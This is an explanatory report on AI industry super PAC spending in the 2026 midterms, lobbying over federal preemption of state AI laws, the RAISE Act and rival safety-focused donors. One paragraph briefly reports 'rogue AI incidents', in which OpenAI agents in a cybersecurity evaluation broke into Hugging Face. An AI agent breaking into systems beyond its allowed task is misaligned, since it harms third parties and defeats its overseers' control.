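That 5% is a share of all their spending, including in the primaries. Bot Mutiny, citing Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into the general election by then, 31% of it in competitive races. All of that 31% was for Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Most of the rest went to candidates in safe seats. The network's general election spending eventually reached about $10 million.

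It could have spent much more, as it still had just over $20 million after the election. Observers who spoke to Sledge thought the AI networks had realised how unpopular the industry was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

Leading the Future also had a political reason to avoid close races. Helping one party win a seat that could decide control of Congress makes enemies in the other party. Hashim and Irwin argue that the network made this mistake anyway by courting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan spending. The network reported no new donations between July and September, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned $25 million gift, so it also had good reason to keep some cash in reserve.

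### The general election results

Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. According to Stan, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, the most the industry spent on a competitive general election race. Counts range from $4.1 million on the morning after the election to $5.2 million in the tracker's later data, probably because some reports arrived late and some counts leave out one of the network's committees.

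Andrews had made the industry's support an issue, calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". In her victory speech she promised that local people would make decisions about their communities, "not the billionaires or data center companies", according to *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026). Support from Building the Future, the network's pro-data-centre super PAC, may have made the nickname more convincing, though nobody has measured how many votes her opponent lost as a result.

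The table lists general election results in races where AI groups spent money, whether in November or in the primary. It leaves out cryptocurrency money. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) is the source for everything except the South Carolina figure, which is Stan's.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future | Annie Andrews (D) |
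| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in the general election, from Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) |
| Michigan Senate | just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (D) |
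| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), including an ad from Alliance for a Better Future | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary, from You Can Push Back | Manny Rutinel (D) |
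| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back support stronger AI regulation. In a Kansas ad, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

The AI groups supported eight Republicans in these races, and seven lost. The losses followed party much more closely than the backers' positions on regulation, since one of the seven, Marques, had the support of Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

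Three weeks before the Michigan election, El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, Hashim and Irwin reported. He still won the Senate seat. But about $1 million from an AI group is a small sum in a Senate race, so the result is weak evidence of how hard the industry would fight a candidate if such a ban had a real chance of passing.

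On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. The votes show how unpopular data centres are, but the measures concern land, electricity and water, and do not limit how a company may train or release a model. Someone could vote against a nearby data centre and have no opinion on licensing frontier developers.

### How safe seats inflate a win rate

The win rates that political groups like to publish can mislead, and Fairshake's is the clearest example. Its spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had supported winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

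The table starts with the 18 competitive races and shows what happens to the win rate as more of the easy ones are added.

| Races included | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 competitive races | 10 | 56% |
| The same 18, plus 18 with a favoured candidate | 28 of 36 | 78% |
| The same 18, plus all 74 with a favoured candidate | 84 of 92 | 91% |

Fairshake did no better in close races in the last row of the table than in the first. (White's total of 84 wins in 92 races differs slightly from the spokesman's, possibly because some races were still undecided.) A super PAC can raise its win rate by giving small sums to more favourites. Weighting the rate by money spent removes much of this effect, and about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported the losing side.

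White's other results often combine crypto and AI money, and crypto dominates the combined figures. On the morning after the election, White counted 12 competitive races with a declared winner. The two industries' super PACs had spent $74.7 million backing the losing side in nine of them. But crypto groups alone had spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio, so the $74.7 million total shows very little about AI groups. According to White's *Election results*, the two industries got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats in the primaries, but only 72% of their money went to the winning side.

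Leading the Future's primary record, 25 wins out of 26, has the same weakness as Fairshake's and also depends on what counts as a win. Tech Influence Watch's *Elections* generally marks a goal as achieved if a candidate the industry supported won or one it opposed lost. Bores's defeat therefore counts as a success for Leading the Future, even though the winner co-sponsored the law that Bores co-wrote.

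The network spent about $13.9 million, or 37% of its federal election spending, on opposing Bores and supporting Graham and Buckhout, and gained no obvious ally from it. The rest of its spending had better results, since many of the candidates it helped will be in Congress. Most of those in safe seats would have won without the network's help, but it may have gained their goodwill.

### Did the money fail?

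The general election results are weak evidence that the AI industry's money failed, although many commentators concluded that it had, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that they won control of Congress. *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) puts their national result a bit more than four points above what public information had suggested. An unexpected swing of that size pushes most close races in the same direction. Graham, Collins and Rogers could all have lost for the same reason, so their defeats are not separate tests of AI money.

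Fairshake made its reputation when Brown lost his seat in 2024. It claimed the credit, but Donald Trump also won Ohio easily that year. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million against Brown, and he won. If the national mood explains that win, it may also explain much of his loss in 2024. Leading the Future may therefore have copied a strategy that never worked as well as Fairshake thought.

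Anger about data centres probably helped Democrats in some places, though its effect is hard to separate from the general swing. Andrews campaigned on it directly, and Brown told supporters in Ohio on election night that "I do not work for data centers". In March, NBC News found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people how important various issues were to them, AI came 29th out of 39, even though it had risen more than any other issue. Rogelberg cited both results in June. Many people apparently disliked AI without basing their vote on it, at least at that point.

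Hashim and Irwin think what they call the "rogue AI incidents" of the following months made some of the network's positions untenable, including its support for overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard. In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR described in August. The timing fits the collapse in donations over the summer and the cautious autumn campaign. But the incidents can't explain the Bores race, which was over before the break-in, and Politico was already reporting in June that the network was unlikely to repeat an attack like the one in that race.

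The network spent $37.6 million without winning its one big contested general election race or getting a friendlier member from New York, but the election doesn't show that AI money drives voters away. Election results don't measure what the network gained from the many small sums it spent on likely winners, since any return would come later, in how those members vote.

### Deterrence

Before the New York primary, White told NPR that a major purpose of the AI super PACs' spending was "sending a message to other candidates" who might take a position on regulation (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Michigan Public, 2026).

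If the spending deters other legislators from regulating AI, the effect will be hard to detect. A state senator who drops a licensing bill for fear of an $8 million attack will rarely say so, and no database records bills that legislators decided not to introduce. Others might introduce weaker bills. Defeating Bores could have been worth $8.2 million to the industry, even though Lasher took the seat, if enough legislators elsewhere became more cautious.

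Such a threat may have had a deterrent effect on the RAISE Act. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, and Hochul signed the weakened act the following month. But the campaign did not target Hochul, she had other reasons to want a law closer to California's, and companies were lobbying her office directly. The timing is consistent with deterrence but far from proves it.

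Events after June suggest that the threat was weaker than it first looked. Calvin told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the New York race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians "don't seem particularly afraid of". He works for the other side and has reason to want this to be true, but the spending data support him. Tech Influence Watch's *Networks* shows about $8 million in attack spending by July, and the final figure was only $8.2 million, nearly all of it against Bores.

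Deterrence is unlikely to explain the lack of further attacks in 2026, because plenty of candidates still provoked the network. El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligence. Rutinel ran on a pro-regulation platform in one of the closest House districts in the country, and Carson had publicly named Rutinel's race as one where Public First would welcome a fight. According to Axios, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia then spent months criticising AI super PAC money and won a seat in the state Senate. Leading the Future attacked none of these candidates on anything like the scale of its campaign against Bores. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which a group trying to frighten legislators away from restrictive bills would not normally do.

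Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress and more discussion of them, although he has an interest in saying so. Sledge told The Intercept that general election candidates were competing in the autumn to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety.

All this evidence comes from people who spoke up, so it can't show how many kept quiet. And a candidate who calls for strict rules in October may still avoid sponsoring them the next year, when the details matter more to companies and fewer voters are watching. The 2026 results alone aren't enough to measure deterrence. Researchers would need to compare what similar legislators introduced, weakened or dropped when they faced different risks of attack. Interviews with staff who draft bills could also help.

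Legislators deciding on a bill have to guess whether anyone would defend them if they became the next target. Bores had about $19 million on his side, but a state legislator with less national attention might have nothing. Carson says that Public First "would welcome another fight like Bores", but Kovacevich told Rogelberg that he found a repeat hard to imagine.

Leading the Future can still return in 2028, since the $20 million it has left would pay for two attacks the size of the one on Bores, even without new donors. Before the election, Hashim and Irwin predicted that the network and its remaining donors would regroup around a new and probably much more partisan plan. The network has not announced such a plan. Becoming more partisan would give up the main advantage of courting both parties.

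## Lobbying in Washington to override state AI laws

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Leading the Future spent more than that to oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. Most lobbying money pays for people's time, so lobbying costs far less than election advertising. It also continues whichever party wins.

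President Trump and several of the country's richest companies have supported preemption, which would override state AI laws, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

### What a company buys

Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to the campaign group Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for 111 of them and Meta for 86. The six companies had paid for 307 in the first quarter, according to the group's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

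In-house lobbyists know their company's products and plans. Outside firms offer contacts and knowledge of how Congress works, and many of their AI specialists learned technology policy in earlier government jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. In the second quarter, 31 of the 324 lobbyists worked for firms that represented at least two of the six companies. Such a firm can learn early what several developers would accept, which helps the developers agree on a position.

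Lobbyists ask for meetings with legislators, their staff and agency officials, and often bring proposed wording. A congressional office may have nobody who knows how developers train or test a model, so a usable draft saves it a lot of work. In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would have decided "without deference" to the department's view. The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing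 law. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Trade associations let companies lobby jointly. According to Issue One, TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter and NetChoice spent $60,000. These sums are small compared with their members' own budgets, but an association can present a demand as the view of a whole industry.

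Executives also have access that barely appears in lobbying reports. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI, according to Issue One. They can give the administration their views there without registering as lobbyists.

### Spending since 2024

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The table compares the six companies' spending in the second quarter of 2026 with the third quarter of 2025. The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), except OpenAI's, which comes from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI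 policy fights* (2026), except Nvidia's and Anthropic's, which come from Issue One.

| Company | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.6 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2 million | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | at least $1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $920,000 | $1.2 million |

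Meta and Google have long had large lobbying operations, and their spending has barely changed. Spending has grown fastest at companies that until recently did very little lobbying. Anthropic's rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later, and OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia spent $4.9 million in 2025, seven times its 2024 total. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight.

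The published totals are counted in different ways, so growth within one source's figures is more reliable than a comparison between sources. The Project On Government Oversight found that the three companies spent 23% more in the third quarter than in the second, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. Issue One's figures for the same companies in that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. The higher total may include reports filed by outside firms as well as the companies' own, which would count some fees twice. Issue One also gives $5.3 million for Alphabet in the second quarter, well above the Axios figure for Google, perhaps because it includes other subsidiaries.

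Estimates of total AI lobbying are even rougher. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) describes a later Bloomberg analysis that put the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the record reported for the fourth quarter, so the later analysis must have counted more broadly.

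### Why the filings do not reveal a company's position

Lobbyists don't have to disclose in their reports whether the client supports or opposes the bills they name. Google lobbied on at least a dozen federal bills about AI and children's online safety in late 2025, according to Axios. Its report would look much the same whether it wanted to pass, weaken or stop them.

No one can tell how much of the money was spent on preemption. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy among its lobbying subjects in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending grew while it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, so some of the increase probably had nothing to do with state laws.

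*AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) summarises a Public Citizen analysis which found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. Many of them represented industries other than AI. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose members worry about AI copying their music, paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, Bloomberg Government found. To learn a company's position, researchers have to rely on its public letters, testimony, leaked drafts and press interviews, and the company chooses what to include in most of these.

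### The case for overriding state laws

The industry's first argument is that companies cannot reasonably follow up to fifty different sets of rules. Trump made this argument in November 2025, when he called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

The argument for overriding state laws is strongest for rules on how developers build a model. A company can change a chatbot's age checks from state to state, but it can't easily train a separate frontier model for New York. The strictest state would therefore set the rule for the whole country, even though most of those affected can't vote there. Conflicting deadlines could also force a company to write several different reports about one incident while its engineers are trying to contain it. Complying would be hardest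 for start-ups.

State rules for frontier developers are less varied than the industry's lobbying suggests. The laws passed in California, New York and Illinois all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts most start-ups. Companies still have reason to worry, since legislators in other states could add conflicting testing or licensing requirements.

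Opponents of preemption also point out that Congress has passed nothing to replace the state laws. In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders through Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition asked for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed, and warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Such a minimum would protect people in states with strict laws, but state rules could still differ above it, which is what the companies object to.

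The second argument is about competition with China. American developers are only months ahead of Chinese ones, and advanced AI has military and cyber uses. If rules delayed American models but not Chinese ones, the United States could lose its lead without making AI any safer, since people everywhere could use the Chinese models instead. China's central government can also set one policy for the whole country.

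The race with China is a weak objection to requiring developers to publish a safety plan, because publishing one need not delay a model. China also regulates its own developers, and requires security assessments before they offer many chatbots to the public. Access to advanced chips probably matters more to the race than state paperwork, and the industry has not always put the race first in chip policy. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists the reversal of a White House ban on selling advanced AI chips to China among the policy changes that benefited the biggest spenders.

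The argument that regulation would help China win the AI race is stronger against more severe restrictions. If the United States banned superintelligence and China did not accept a similar limit, the United States would be giving up the race, so the industry would have a much better case against such a ban than it has against the state laws it has fought so far.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans made the first serious attempt at preemption by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in their budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models or automated decision systems. Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz supported the idea. The bill included no federal safety duties to replace the state laws.

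The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Every provision in such a budget bill must affect the federal budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. States that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

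Opposition came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, many because their states had laws of their own to defend. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whose home state of Tennessee protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions, then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

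The vote overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it only after the compromise collapsed, and many other Republicans had been ready to pass a budget bill containing it. But the proposal failed even though it needed no Democratic votes, which suggests that Republican state officials had more influence over their senators on this issue than the companies did.

### The defence bill and the executive order

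Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Republican leaders looked for a way to add it to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and can include measures that would fail on their own. Trump publicly backed the effort, and Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, ran ads supporting preemption.

The defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Republican governors and some Republican members of Congress still objected to overriding state AI laws. Leaders gave up the effort in early December because they did not want to endanger the bill over an unrelated dispute. Supporters had not agreed on what federal rules, if any, should replace the state laws.

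Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify state laws it considered too onerous, and states with such laws could lose some broadband funds. Trump also asked for draft legislation that would override state AI laws except in some areas, including child safety.

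The order could pressure states but could not cancel their laws. Federal law overrides state law when Congress passes a statute or an agency makes a valid rule under one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even so, a governor deciding on a bill that month had to consider the risk of a federal lawsuit and lost funding.

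### How New York's RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Besides requiring reports, the bill would have barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. The state could have fined a developer up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

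Governor Kathy Hochul then had several months to decide whether to sign the bill. A New York governor can offer to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, afterwards. This gives lobbyists who lost in the legislature a second chance, and they need to persuade only the governor's office. Technology trade groups pressed Hochul to veto the bill or rewrite it.

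Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 in return for large changes. The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also aligned much of the text with California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's law remained stricter in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new state office oversees the law.

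The changes turned a law that could have stopped a release into one that mainly requires disclosure. This probably mattered more to frontier developers than the lower fines, because even $30 million is small for a company with billions in revenue. The changes also weakened the argument that state laws form a patchwork, since New York's and California's laws now largely match.

Lobbying is a likely reason the release ban was removed, but Hochul also wanted to follow California's approach, and Trump issued his order threatening state AI laws days before she signed. The amendments do not record who asked for each change, so their text does not show which of these led to the removal.

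### The 2026 bargain over federal rules

In 2026, supporters of preemption began to offer federal rules for AI developers in exchange for overriding state laws. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years while placing new requirements on the most powerful developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

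The draft had opponents on all sides. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Preemption has been so hard to pass partly because it takes power from state legislators in both parties, and members of Congress often depend on those legislators at home.

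Some companies opposed the draft too, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Their opposition to a national framework suggests that at least some companies cared more about how strict the rules were than about whether they were uniform, though others may have objected that three years of uniformity was too short.

Trahan and Obernolte rewrote the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it in July. They narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill addressed, which left states in charge of child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft. But the narrower preemption still covered SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as Hashim notes, so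 frontier developers would have kept the part that mattered most to them.

A bipartisan group of senators worked on a similar exchange. Their draft would override state AI laws, but it would also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had expected the bill to be introduced within about a week, but it was not among the main frontier bills under discussion in early December.

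Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Companies that wanted no new federal duties benefited from the delay, but it would be hard to show that they caused it. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Bloomberg Government that parties are less willing to pass sweeping laws in a midterm year because the other side might claim a victory. The June draft also lacked powerful sponsors. The Institute for Law & AI praised it as the best federal attempt so far, but noted that its two main sponsors were fairly junior and neither seemed to have their party leadership's support.

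### Federal controls without a new law

While Congress debated, the administration issued an executive order in early June 2026 calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order created no licensing requirement. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, complained that a voluntary system fostered a "Wild West environment", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*.

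On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies can sell abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what it requires of developers.

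These controls went further than any of the three state frontier laws, which mainly require disclosure. They came from the same administration that had tried to block state regulation as too burdensome. Anthropic complied with the order while lobbying and negotiating as usual, and got the models back in less than three weeks. The case shows that a government can act quickly against a frontier developer, but a temporary order against one company is a much smaller threat to the industry than a permanent ban.

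By December the administration was adding requirements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Three bills that leave state laws in place

Members of Congress had put forward three major frontier AI proposals by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares their main differences, as Hashim and colleagues describe them.

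| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who evaluates models | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (D) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Independent organisations | A licence before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards and liability for models' unintended actions against others |

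The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the government could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately.

Trahan's proposals show how much the politics of preemption changed in six months. Her June draft would have frozen state rules on AI development, her July bill would have overridden only state rules on catastrophic risk, and her revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, says it leaves room for states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release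 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Several things changed over those months, including the summer's rogue AI incidents and the Democrats' victory in the midterms. Four of the five sponsors are Democrats, and Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. So the three texts are better evidence of what Democrats now want than of a settled agreement between the parties.

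Lobbying reports for October to December are not due until January 2027, so the public cannot yet see which companies lobbied on the three proposals. The current Congress also ends that month, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever they pass.

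## Divisions within the AI industry over regulation

Anthropic and the investors behind Leading the Future have each given tens of millions of dollars to rival political groups. They disagree about who should check frontier models and whether states should make their own rules. OpenAI's president gave money to one side, and some of his staff gave to the other. But no frontier developer is known to have asked for a ban on superintelligence, and the head of Anthropic has argued that stopping AI development would not work.

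### Public First and its donors

Two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First to counter Leading the Future, a few months after that network's own launch. Like Leading the Future, Public First has a super PAC for each party. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. A third super PAC is also called Public First. Citation Needed's *Public First* counts $23.3 million in election spending by the network, about two-thirds of it in support of Democrats. Leading the Future's network spent $37.6 million.

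The parent organisation, Public First Action, is a dark money group. In June 2026 it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against attacks on candidates who favour regulation. If the figure is right, the group had raised more than the roughly $76 million that outside donors gave Leading the Future's super PACs. But no filing confirms it, and the fundraising totals Leading the Future announced far exceeded those in its filings.

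Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections, although many news outlets had assumed it would pay for election advertising. Anthropic disclosed the condition only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the second gift that neither donation could be used to influence a federal, state or local election.

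The condition only partly limits Anthropic's role in elections. If Anthropic pays for the group's polling, staff and policy campaigns, the group can send other donors' money to the super PACs. Tax rules also prevent a 501(c)(4) from making election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election spending must stay below half of the total. A large gift for other purposes therefore raises the amount the group can spend on elections. Some policy advertising also comes close to campaigning. Public First Action told viewers in one ad that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards.

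Most of the network's election money comes from people the public can't identify. By the end of September, Public First Action had supplied about $7.9 million of the $8.4 million the Republican arm had raised, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. It also gave the Democratic arm nearly $10 million between April and June, Axios reported. Anthropic's condition rules out its own gifts as the source, so other donors must have provided almost $18 million. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* noted the irony that a group demanding transparency from AI companies hides its own donors. Leading the Future's super PACs, by contrast, name nearly all of their donors.

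Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million of his own money in May. He and five colleagues gave about $3.15 million in total, according to Citation Needed's tracker. The tracker groups these gifts under Anthropic's name, so a reader could mistake them for company money. Other named donors include Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000 and told Transformer that Leading the Future had motivated him. An employee of Meta's superintelligence lab gave $50,000 to the Republican arm.

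Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC with no particular focus on AI. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) describes the gift as part of a recent turn to Republican causes that coincided with the company's efforts to improve relations with the Trump administration.

#### What Public First wants

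Public First Action campaigns for safety standards, transparency, accountability and whistleblower protection, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) describes a candidate questionnaire that covers these subjects as well as children, jobs, national security and the division of power between states and Washington.

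Anthropic (2026) listed narrower priorities when it announced its first gift. It wanted transparency rules for the most powerful models, controls on chip exports, and targeted regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also opposed preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". By July the company considered transparency insufficient and called for independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to "slow or block" the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm. These rules would be much stricter than the state laws that Leading the Future wants to override, but they would still let a developer build and sell any model that met them.

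### Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with money from tech workers, trade unions and parents. It had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). But its super PAC reported less than $400,000 in cash at the end of June, so most of the $5 million was probably pledges or money held elsewhere. The super PAC reported another $1.65 million in donations in October.

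Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that the group's donors include seven OpenAI employees, who gave more than $215,000 in total. Some of them study AI's risks for a living. Their gifts were less than 1% of the $25 million that Greg Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future, but the donations made the disagreement inside OpenAI public.

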